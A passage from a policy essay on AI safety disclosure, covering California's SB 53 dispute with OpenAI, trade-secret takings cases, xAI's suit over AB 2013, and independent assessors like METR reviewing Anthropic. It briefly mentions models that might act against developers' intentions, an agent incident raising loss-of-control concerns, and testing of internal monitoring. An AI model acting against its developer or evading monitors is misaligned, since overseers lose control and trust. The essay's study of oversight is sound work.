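The comparison supports the prediction that developers will often claim secrecy when nobody checks, but it isn't enough to predict the rate. A fracking form has a row for each ingredient, so omissions are easy to see and count. A safety report is prose, which a developer can word so that omissions are hard to notice. Chemists can also sample a fluid or test a product independently, whereas outsiders can't reconstruct an unpublished safety test by using the finished model. AI should be easier to supervise in one respect, because only a few companies build frontier models, while thousands file with the EPA.

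### The first year in California

The main public dispute of the first year was over information that OpenAI left out of its reports, not a redacted passage. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published its framework for complying with SB 53. The framework says that OpenAI will assess each new model and give it a risk tier from one to three for each of cyberattack, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier requires particular safeguards.

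OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. In its reports, OpenAI assesses the models under an older document, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It says the newer framework explains how its practices match legal requirements.

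That explanation works better for some categories than for others. The older framework covers cyberattack, and OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating in that category, "critical". But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face incident made most prominent. Whether OpenAI broke the law may depend on whether it assigned the tiers without publishing them. Outsiders can't tell whether it did. OpenAI did not present the missing tiers as a redaction, so it gave no justification that outsiders could examine.

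The dispute also shows why publication is useful. The Midas Project found the problem by comparing OpenAI's public framework with its public reports. If OpenAI had redacted the description of its tiers, nobody outside the company could have noticed that they were missing.

California is still working out how to apply the law. Singer and colleagues say that one of the state's early decisions must be how much detail safety frameworks should contain. They also want the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The study has close links to the people it discusses. Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, helped lead the original California report and now works at Anthropic, and another co-author has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

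The state has been more active over the Hugging Face incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August 2026. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that he served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. He sued the company in mid-November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarises the allegation that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

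Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a case about deceptive safety claims and danger to the public. Public nuisance law long predates SB 53 and doesn't depend on what a company has published. To show deception, though, the state has to compare a company's statements with its conduct. Safety documents give the state more statements to use, which may encourage developers to say less in them.

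SB 53's own penalties are small for the companies it covers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion earns in less than eleven minutes. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties.

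## When forced disclosure of trade secrets breaks the law

The redaction clauses in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act protect the states as well as the developers. A company that had to publish its secrets could bring a takings claim, arguing that the government had taken its property without paying. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes SB 53's clause as a safety valve that makes such claims less likely. A state that adopted Hattingh's limit and made developers publish secrets that bear on catastrophic risk would lose some of this protection.

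Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the government may take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation, and the rule binds the states too. A court therefore has to decide whether a disclosure law takes property and, if so, whether the company has a way to be compensated.

### The tests a court applies

A court first asks whether the information is property, which for a disclosure law depends on whether compliance would reveal a trade secret. If rivals could not profit from anything in a published summary, the company has lost nothing and the claim fails. Musser notes that the law is unclear on whether other intellectual property counts as property. Patents may not, because the Supreme Court described them in 2018 as "public franchises" that the executive branch can cancel in at least some circumstances.

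The court may then apply the total wipeout rule from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), under which a regulation generally takes land if it leaves the owner with no economically beneficial use of it, even if the regulation serves a good purpose. Publication seems to leave the owner of a trade secret in the same position. But *Lucas* was about land, and the Supreme Court said in the same opinion that regulation may make other kinds of property worthless.

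If the wipeout rule doesn't apply, the court weighs three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): the regulation's economic impact, how far it upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably based its investment, and the character of the government's action. Musser says the meaning of "character" is often mysterious, but roughly, the court asks whether the government has regulated the property or in effect seized it. Courts have no formula for weighing the factors, and a single factor can decide a case.

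### *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*

American companies must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it, and they submit test data to support the application. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data. Amendments that Congress passed in 1978 let the EPA use one company's data to judge a rival's application, in many cases only if the rival offered to pay. They also let the EPA release safety data to the public, even if the data contained trade secrets. Monsanto sued, and a district court blocked these provisions.

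In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Justice Blackmun wrote for the Supreme Court that Monsanto's data were property to the extent that Missouri law protected them as trade secrets. He then relied on one *Penn Central* factor, the company's expectations, and judged those expectations by what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Could later disclosure be a taking? |
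|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about whether the EPA could disclose safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA could not disclose trade secrets, or use them for a rival's application without consent | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could disclose most safety data, and could use them for rivals after set periods or for payment | No |

During the earliest period, the Trade Secrets Act already punished officials for unauthorised leaks, but Blackmun did not regard it as a promise of secrecy. He reasoned that the public had long worried about pesticides, so a manufacturer should have foreseen that the government might one day favour disclosure. O'Connor (1984) dissented on this point in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company*. Under the majority's view, if Larkfield gave CAISI its elicitation method without an express promise of confidentiality, the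 Trade Secrets Act alone would not support a takings claim.

From 1972 to 1978, federal law explicitly promised that the EPA would not disclose Monsanto's trade secrets or use them to evaluate a competitor's application without Monsanto's consent. Justice Blackmun reasoned that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors, so it didn't matter that Monsanto could still use its data after publication. The EPA could also take the secret by using the data to approve a rival's product, even if the rival never saw the data. A testing agency might face a similar claim if it promised to use Larkfield's elicitation software only on Larkfield's models and then used it to help a competitor.

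The Court did not strike down any part of the law. It held that the district court had been wrong to block the provisions, because Monsanto could sue the United States for compensation under the Tucker Act, after arbitration where the pesticide law provided for it. A company that sues the federal government over a disclosure law can therefore usually hope for compensation, but not for an order preventing disclosure.

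### *Philip Morris v. Reilly*

In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law that required tobacco companies to report every added ingredient in each brand, in order of quantity. The state could publish a brand's list if its health department had a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that publication "could reduce risks to public health" and the attorney general advised that it would not be an unconstitutional taking.

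The companies guarded their recipes closely. Only a few people in each company knew a whole formula, and suppliers disguised their packages. Rivals had chemically analysed each other's products but had not been able to copy them. An ordered list of ingredients would have made copying much easier.

In *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, ruled for the companies, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. Judge Bruce Selya thought that publishing a secret is a taking whenever its owner reasonably expected it to stay secret, however much the public gains. Musser says this applies the total wipeout rule. Judge Torruella applied the *Penn Central* factors instead. He objected that Selya's approach would cast doubt on many existing laws, such as one that lets the EPA disclose confidential data on chemicals when necessary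 to protect health.

The companies had received no promise like the one made to Monsanto. They still had reason to expect secrecy, because Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets and no American government published full recipes by brand. Torruella did not think the state could remove that expectation merely by passing the law the companies were challenging. Massachusetts relied on a 1919 Supreme Court decision that manufacturers must give buyers "fair information" about what they sell. Torruella replied that the names of the harmful ingredients might be enough.

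The law could have done enormous economic harm, since a brand such as Marlboro was worth billions of dollars. But the character of the state's action decided the case. The law would destroy the secrets completely, and the state only had to find that publication "could" help. Other states had found less destructive methods. Texas collected full lists and kept the trade secrets in them confidential, while Minnesota published whether a product contained certain dangerous substances, such as arsenic and formaldehyde. The companies complied with both laws without complaint. Torruella added that he might have reconsidered if Massachusetts had convinced him that its law was tailored to promote health and was the best way to do so.

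Massachusetts also gave the companies no way to claim compensation, and Musser says this is why the court invalidated the whole scheme. No other court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. The decision doesn't bind the federal courts in California or New York, but a developer would cite it there.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)*, 2025). It made takings claims under both the wipeout rule and *Penn Central*, and argued that the law was too vague and violated its freedom of speech.

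AB 2013 covers twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, how many data points they contain, when the developer collected the data, and whether it cleaned them (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Developers may give ranges for the size of datasets that keep changing. The law also covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before California passed it. Sokhansanj thinks the earlier start date could help xAI, because a company can't plan for a disclosure duty that doesn't yet exist.

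The law requires only a "high-level summary", which is the weak point in xAI's case. OpenAI and Anthropic have published general summaries without suing. xAI published one the day after it filed the lawsuit and said that the summary revealed no trade secrets. xAI argues that full compliance would require it to disclose more. If California accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that the law takes anything from it.

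On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement against the company while the case continued. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI's takings claim faltered because the company had not identified one. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI called differences between developers' datasets competitively important, but never alleged that its own datasets were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI can try again with specific evidence, which courts often let companies file under seal.

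xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judges heard arguments on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. xAI says that even a partial account of its sources would show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the company still hasn't named a specific secret it would have to publish. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The appeal concerns only the injunction, and the district court has paused the rest of the case. Developers must still comply with AB 2013 in the meantime.

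### The free-speech argument

The First Amendment restricts laws that make companies speak as well as laws that silence them. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government can generally require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product if the requirement is reasonable. Other rules on commercial speech must pass intermediate scrutiny, a stricter test. Outside commercial speech, courts often apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

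The Ninth Circuit has recently ruled both for and against companies challenging disclosure laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) reports that in September 2024 the court found X Corp. likely to succeed against parts of AB 587, a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated content. According to PPC Land, the court's 2025 decision in *Stolfi* generally requires strict scrutiny when a law makes a company inform the public directly, unless the statement is commercial speech. The court treated drug companies' price reports as commercial speech and upheld the Oregon law requiring them.

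Bernal thought summaries of training data are probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but an injunction requires that success be likely. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief, which argues for a more relaxed standard for accurate information about commercial products.

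A safety framework is harder to call commercial speech, because Larkfield's account of how it manages the risk of a biological attack matters to everyone, not only potential buyers. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could affect laws such as SB 53. Hattingh thinks legislatures can avoid most of the difficulty by requiring only factual disclosures reasonably related to safety. A test score fits that description better than a company's opinion about whether its risks are acceptable.

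### A score, a test method and a data mix

Suppose a state considers requiring Larkfield to publish its score of 3 out of 20 on the intrusion tasks, the program it used to bring out the model's full ability, or the exact proportions of its training data. No court has ruled on disclosure requirements like these, so the entries below are inferences from the cases above.

| Test | Capability score | Test method | Training-data mix |
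|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a trade secret? | Seldom for a released model, which rivals can often test for themselves. Possibly for an unreleased one. | Probably, if Larkfield has guarded it and rivals don't already use it. | Probably, if the mix is distinctive. |
| Does publication destroy the secret's value? | Yes if the score is a secret, though release would usually end that secrecy anyway. | Yes. | Yes. |
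| Did Larkfield reasonably expect secrecy? | Weak claim, since developers often publish scores. | Stronger, especially where the law has allowed redactions. | Strong for exact proportions, weaker for general sources now that AB 2013 exists. |
| How large is the economic impact? | Usually small. | Possibly large. | Possibly very large. |
| What is the character of the rule? | It tells the public directly about a danger. | It helps readers interpret the score, but a confidential filing might be enough. | It reveals part of the recipe and says little about what the model can do. |

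Larkfield's best claim is over its training-data mix, because the mix closely resembles the tobacco recipes. Before the Massachusetts law, the public could see a combined list of everything in American cigarettes, but not which ingredients went into which brand. AB 2013's general summary is closer to the combined list. Publishing the exact mix would reveal the proportions too, which competitors could combine with what they learn from the model's answers. It could also create a new danger, because Musser notes that even high-level information about how developers collect data can help attackers plant harmful examples where the next model will pick them up. A court that doubted whether publication made anyone safer would have good reason to rule against the state.

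Scores are safer to require because they seldom reveal how a developer achieved them. The Massachusetts law also required tobacco companies to report each brand's nicotine yield. They did so without challenging that requirement, so no court ruled on it, but they evidently thought a measurement was less worth defending than the recipe. Federal pesticide law has made a similar distinction since 1978. The EPA can release health and safety data but must protect manufacturing processes unless it finds that disclosure is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk of injury.

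Even so, *Monsanto* shows that a result can be a trade secret, because the data in that case were mostly test results. They were valuable partly because a rival could use them in its own application instead of paying for new tests. A rival couldn't use Larkfield's intrusion score this way, because it describes only Larkfield's model. But if the model is unreleased, the fact that the ability is achievable may be a secret. Under Selya's approach, publishing the score six weeks before release could be a taking even if the secret would have lasted only those six weeks, though the state might owe very little compensation.

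A state could avoid most of these claims by requiring scores only when a developer releases a model, but the public would then learn nothing about dangerous models that companies use internally. A score is also hard to interpret without knowing the elicitation method. The state could require Larkfield to publish the score with a general description of the method, such as the number of attempts and the kinds of tools, and to file the program itself confidentially. This would follow Texas's approach, which Torruella considered a reasonable alternative to publication.

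### Musser's advice to regulators

Musser would rely less on disclosure and more on performance standards. A legislature could forbid Larkfield to release a model that succeeds at too many intrusion tasks unless the company has adequate safeguards. This might cost Larkfield far more than publishing a score, but it would probably carry less risk of a takings claim. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling objects made from eagle parts, even though the ban left lawful owners with almost no way to profit from them. A ban on releasing a model would leave Larkfield's secrets intact, but officials would still need some confidential information as evidence that the model met the standard.

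Where disclosure is necessary, Musser advises legislatures not to promise secrecy. If developers must submit information in return for a benefit such as a licence, legislatures can state in the law from the start that officials may publish it later. *Monsanto* supports this, since the company had no claim over data it submitted after the 1978 amendments. But developers often share information because they are promised secrecy. Where testing is voluntary, as it is at CAISI, a developer without that promise could decline.

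The advice also raises the question of "unconstitutional conditions". Under this doctrine, the government may not make someone give up a constitutional right, here the right to compensation, in exchange for a benefit with little or no connection to the property. Monsanto argued that the registration rules did this. Blackmun disagreed because Monsanto knew the conditions, the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest, and Monsanto submitted the data voluntarily to gain the advantages of registration.

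Torruella did not think the reasoning in *Monsanto* could save the Massachusetts law. Monsanto had received a licence and a period of exclusive use for some of its data, but the tobacco companies got only permission to keep selling a lawful product. The Supreme Court similarly said in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that selling raisins across state lines was not a special government benefit. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about conditions on the sale of hazardous substances.

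Frontier AI resembles both cases. Developers don't need a licence to release a model in the United States, so a state that required publication as a condition of doing business there would offer them about as much in return as Massachusetts did. But the required information could concern a serious hazard, as it did with pesticides. A licensing system would strengthen the government's position, although Musser reports that some scholars would still object. Hattingh suggests offering an optional benefit, such as protection from some lawsuits, in exchange for disclosure. A company could refuse and keep its secrets, which makes the condition easier to defend but lets the most secretive developers stay out.

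Musser considers a compensation procedure perhaps the most important safeguard, because a court is unlikely to strike down a whole law if companies have a workable way to claim payment. The model is the arbitration system in *Monsanto*. The Supreme Court required companies to use that system before suing the government, but did not decide challenges to the arbitration itself, so Musser slightly overstates the ruling by saying that the Court approved the system.

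Compensation could be expensive. Suppose Larkfield's elicitation program cost $2 million to write, and a buyer would pay $20 million for exclusive use of it. If publication ended that exclusivity, the state could owe about $20 million, because compensation is usually measured by the loss in market value. Requiring five developers to publish comparable programs could cost the state $100 million, while requiring them to publish five scores for released models might cost it nothing.

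Finally, Musser advises being ready to litigate. The government doesn't always have to pay for property it takes in an emergency, and states have more freedom when they protect public health. Musser thinks these principles arguably cover rules that make frontier developers share information about their safety tests. But Massachusetts lost even though it also said it was protecting public health. A state defending an AI rule should therefore collect evidence that publishing the information would reduce the danger more than a confidential filing would.

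### Disclosure in the public interest in Europe

European law more explicitly lets legislatures require disclosure. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive protects companies from people who obtain, use or disclose their secrets unlawfully, but it doesn't affect EU or national rules that require a company to disclose a secret to the public or the authorities for reasons of public interest. It also protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing, if they act to protect the general public interest.

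Larkfield could not defeat an EU law requiring it to publish its test method just by showing that the method was a trade secret. It could still rely on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires fair compensation when the authorities deprive someone of property, and argue that the law went further than necessary. In the AI Act, EU lawmakers were cautious about requiring disclosure. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, which is meant to be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed.

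European judges also expect a company to be specific about its secrets. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice let the European Medicines Agency release a report on a clinical trial by PTC Therapeutics, because the company had not explained concretely how disclosing particular passages would harm it.

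## Independent assessors inside the companies and what they may publish

An independent assessor can read a developer's secrets and publish only a verdict on the risk. Rivals never see the secrets, so a law requiring such assessments would be easier to defend against a takings claim than one requiring the developer to publish them. The public also learns more than it would from a confidential filing, because it gets an opinion from someone who has seen the evidence and doesn't work for the company.

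Suppose Larkfield lets three assessors work in its offices for two months. They read the test reports, interview the staff who tried to bring out the model's abilities, and rerun some of the intrusion tasks. They then publish a page in which they agree with Larkfield that the model has not crossed the cyberattack threshold. How far readers can rely on that page depends largely on the terms Larkfield and the assessors agreed on before the work began.

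### The terms of an engagement

Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually give assessors access to non-public information through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments.

The companies usually choose the assessor too. Anthropic, for example, invited METR to carry out the assessment that METR published in November 2026 (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR takes no payment for such work. Donors fund METR, and its *Updates* page lists about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR accepts free access to the companies' models, and its policy is to disclose any unavoidable conflict of interest in its reports. According to MINT Research, AVERI similarly refuses cash from frontier AI companies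 and their executives but accepts free model use from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

An assessor that refuses a developer's money still isn't fully independent, because it needs the developer's permission to come in and may not be invited back if it publishes an unwelcome report. Donations are also unlikely to cover regular audits of every frontier developer. Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested a pooled industry fund, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

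Confidentiality terms restrict what an assessor's staff may tell one another as well as outsiders. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of sensitivity. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, on the developer's premises, or having an AI system summarise it. The assessors would have to trust that summary, which would be hard if the developer's own model had written it.

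Working on the developer's premises keeps documents off the assessor's computers. When three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' messages from about 1,300 transcripts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that developers and evaluators have discussed having company employees watch such teams work. An observer can stop an assessor from photographing a screen, but staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and the developer learns which questions the assessor is pursuing.

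Another measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would cause few problems if it applied to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not have worked as it did in 2026, when it studied Anthropic's research, evaluated new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and sent an employee to OpenAI for three weeks to test its internal monitoring. Few organisations can do this work, and an assessor that has seen only one laboratory would struggle to tell whether that laboratory's practices are unusually good or bad. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing.

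The developer normally reads the draft before publication. Brundage and colleagues would give the developer a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. Larkfield could then improve the report by showing that the assessors had misread a chart. But if it could remove an embarrassing chart by calling it confidential, readers would lose that information, perhaps without realising it.

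In October 2026, METR set out an approach in which it reserves the right to disclose whether a developer used its power to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. This lets somebody who has read the full text tell the public how much the redacted part mattered, whereas under the California and New York laws the developer explains its own redactions.

### AVERI's assurance levels and the Illinois audit

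Two audits with the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of confidence. AVERI's founding paper, by Brundage and colleagues, therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion.

| Level | Basis for the conclusion | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. | The best of existing practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI generally. |
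| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company. | The near-term goal for the leading developers. |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes. | Not yet feasible. |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. | Not yet feasible. |

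At the lowest level, Larkfield's assessors might test the model they received and accept the company's account of its own testing. At the second level, they might question the staff separately and check the company's account against compute records. At the highest level, they would need to establish that Larkfield had no undisclosed model that was more capable.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that each verdict carry conditions and expire when they no longer hold. If Larkfield gave its model better tools a week after the audit, for example, the assessors' finding would no longer describe the current product.

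Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to MINT Research, the law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission an independent compliance audit every year from 1 January 2028 and publish a high-level summary. AVERI endorsed the bill.

An auditor can check compliance only against a definite promise. If Larkfield's framework says that its staff will make ten attempts at each intrusion task with the best available tools, the auditor can check the records. If it promises "appropriate" elicitation, the auditor will struggle to find a breach, and Larkfield could pass every year with poor tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are also too general to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks outside researchers would do more good at present by investigating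 the risks directly, as scientists test hypotheses, than by auditing compliance. Illinois's audits will be more useful if the state or the industry agrees on specific standards before 2028.

### The autumn dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. The companies feared that the findings could reveal trade secrets.

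The public statements and the negotiating position are not quite contradictory, because a company can let evaluators publish any verdict and still insist on removing technical details. But a third person, who knew of the laboratories' past dealings, told Reuters that the information developers most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this had led to arguments and redactions. Larkfield's elicitation method is an example, because assessors who couldn't describe it could publish their verdict but not the main reason for believing it.

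Reuters reported that the talks changed quickly. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face and others. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

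METR's published terms suggest that its position at Anthropic improved during these weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR released on 20 October, had begun under the old terms. It states that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes expected different terms in future. In the assessment of 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions. The November statement does not mention a veto.

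That was a gain for METR, but "any non-public information" covers nearly everything an assessor goes inside a company to see. Anthropic still decided how much of the evidence readers would get.

### What a leak could cost

Developers have good reason to worry about embedded assessors. Someone who spends weeks with the research staff may learn which expensive ideas worked and which failed, knowledge that could save a rival months of work. The assessor could reveal this without meaning to. Suppose one of Larkfield's assessors later visits a competitor and asks why it doesn't use a certain training method. The competitor could infer from the question that another laboratory takes the method seriously, and Larkfield would probably never find out.

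Assessors who work with several developers hold secrets belonging to each of them, usually with far smaller security budgets than the developers have. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. It called both near-misses and increased its security spending.

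Leaks could also make AI development more dangerous. If rapid progress leaves too little time for safety work, a report that helps other developers move faster adds to the risk the assessors were there to measure. A developer could sincerely hold this concern and also profit from keeping its methods secret.

These arguments justify strict rules for assessors and caution about technical details, but they are weaker as reasons to keep assessors out. A developer's own researchers know more than any assessor, and some leave for competitors. California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. Adding two or three assessors to a workforce in the thousands increases the risk only slightly, especially if the assessors accept restrictions that employees don't.

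A developer has reason to show assessors a great deal but remove some details from the report they publish, because competitors will read it. Protecting those details doesn't justify changing the assessors' conclusion, which seldom reveals a technique.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the most useful case so far, because the assessors saw a great deal but could publish little of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and used free model access from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

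*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing its access as unprecedented. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR received measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the amount of computation used in each area, and benchmark scores for internal models. It also received Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. This let METR examine how fast the models were improving and why.

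METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Taken literally, that would mean the pace would have been only about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's added contribution:

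total acceleration = 2 − 1 = 1

part not due to AI = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

pace without it = 1 + 0.2 = 1.2

METR called the 80 percent substantially uncertain, and thought that other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

The published part of the evidence rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Because METR published these other estimates, readers can see how much the 1.9 figure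 depends on the method.

Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with the Mythos model. No outsider could have included the unreleased models without Anthropic's data.

Anthropic let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the key evidence behind them to avoid speeding up other developers. METR published a table listing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table was difficult to write because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what they were meant to hide.

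Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. Bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computation, prevent faster research from producing equally fast progress. METR reported that it had not observed one that would stop progress from accelerating further. This conclusion probably matters more to a government than the exact rate of past progress, because it concerns how much time officials have to act. But it is much harder for readers to check than the past rate.

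### When the private report was less reassuring

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

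METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI research. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold. Admitting that uncertainty would have told rivals very little about Anthropic's methods.

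The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues covered a different danger, that Anthropic's models might act against their developer's intentions in high-stakes settings. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the August report. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these gave METR a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than the public evidence would have supported.

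A careful reader of the public report could not have reached that judgement. METR couldn't show readers the examples, but it helped them by saying in which direction the examples had moved its opinion. Without METR's review, the public would have known only that the report had redactions.

An outside review adds less when the assessor doesn't consider what the company left out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's report of February 2026, notes that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey on using the models. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the assessors received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so they could see what Anthropic wanted to withhold. They also obtained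 further evidence in writing and conversation.

METR has seldom lost important material to redaction. Sato, of METR, listed the material METR removed from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 and said none of it affected the conclusions.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What readers lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Included OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assurances | Details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report |
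| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Nothing from METR's text, although Anthropic could have vetoed it |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data over eleven weeks and about fifteen interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, over which it had the most formal power, and removed the most from the November assessment, where METR had better terms. This is probably because the October review mostly judged whether Anthropic's arguments were convincing, whereas the November assessment depended on data about how Anthropic improves its models. Better contract terms may therefore do little to get evidence about AI research published, because evidence of danger in that area is also evidence of commercial success.

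### What a reader can infer from a bare verdict

Return to Larkfield's assessors, who publish only their opinion that the model has not crossed the threshold. Before their report, suppose a reader thought there was a 40 percent chance that it had. The value of the report depends on how often assessors like these would give a favourable verdict wrongly. Suppose they would say "not crossed" 90 percent of the time when that was true, and 20 percent of the time when it was false. The chance that the model has crossed despite their verdict is then:

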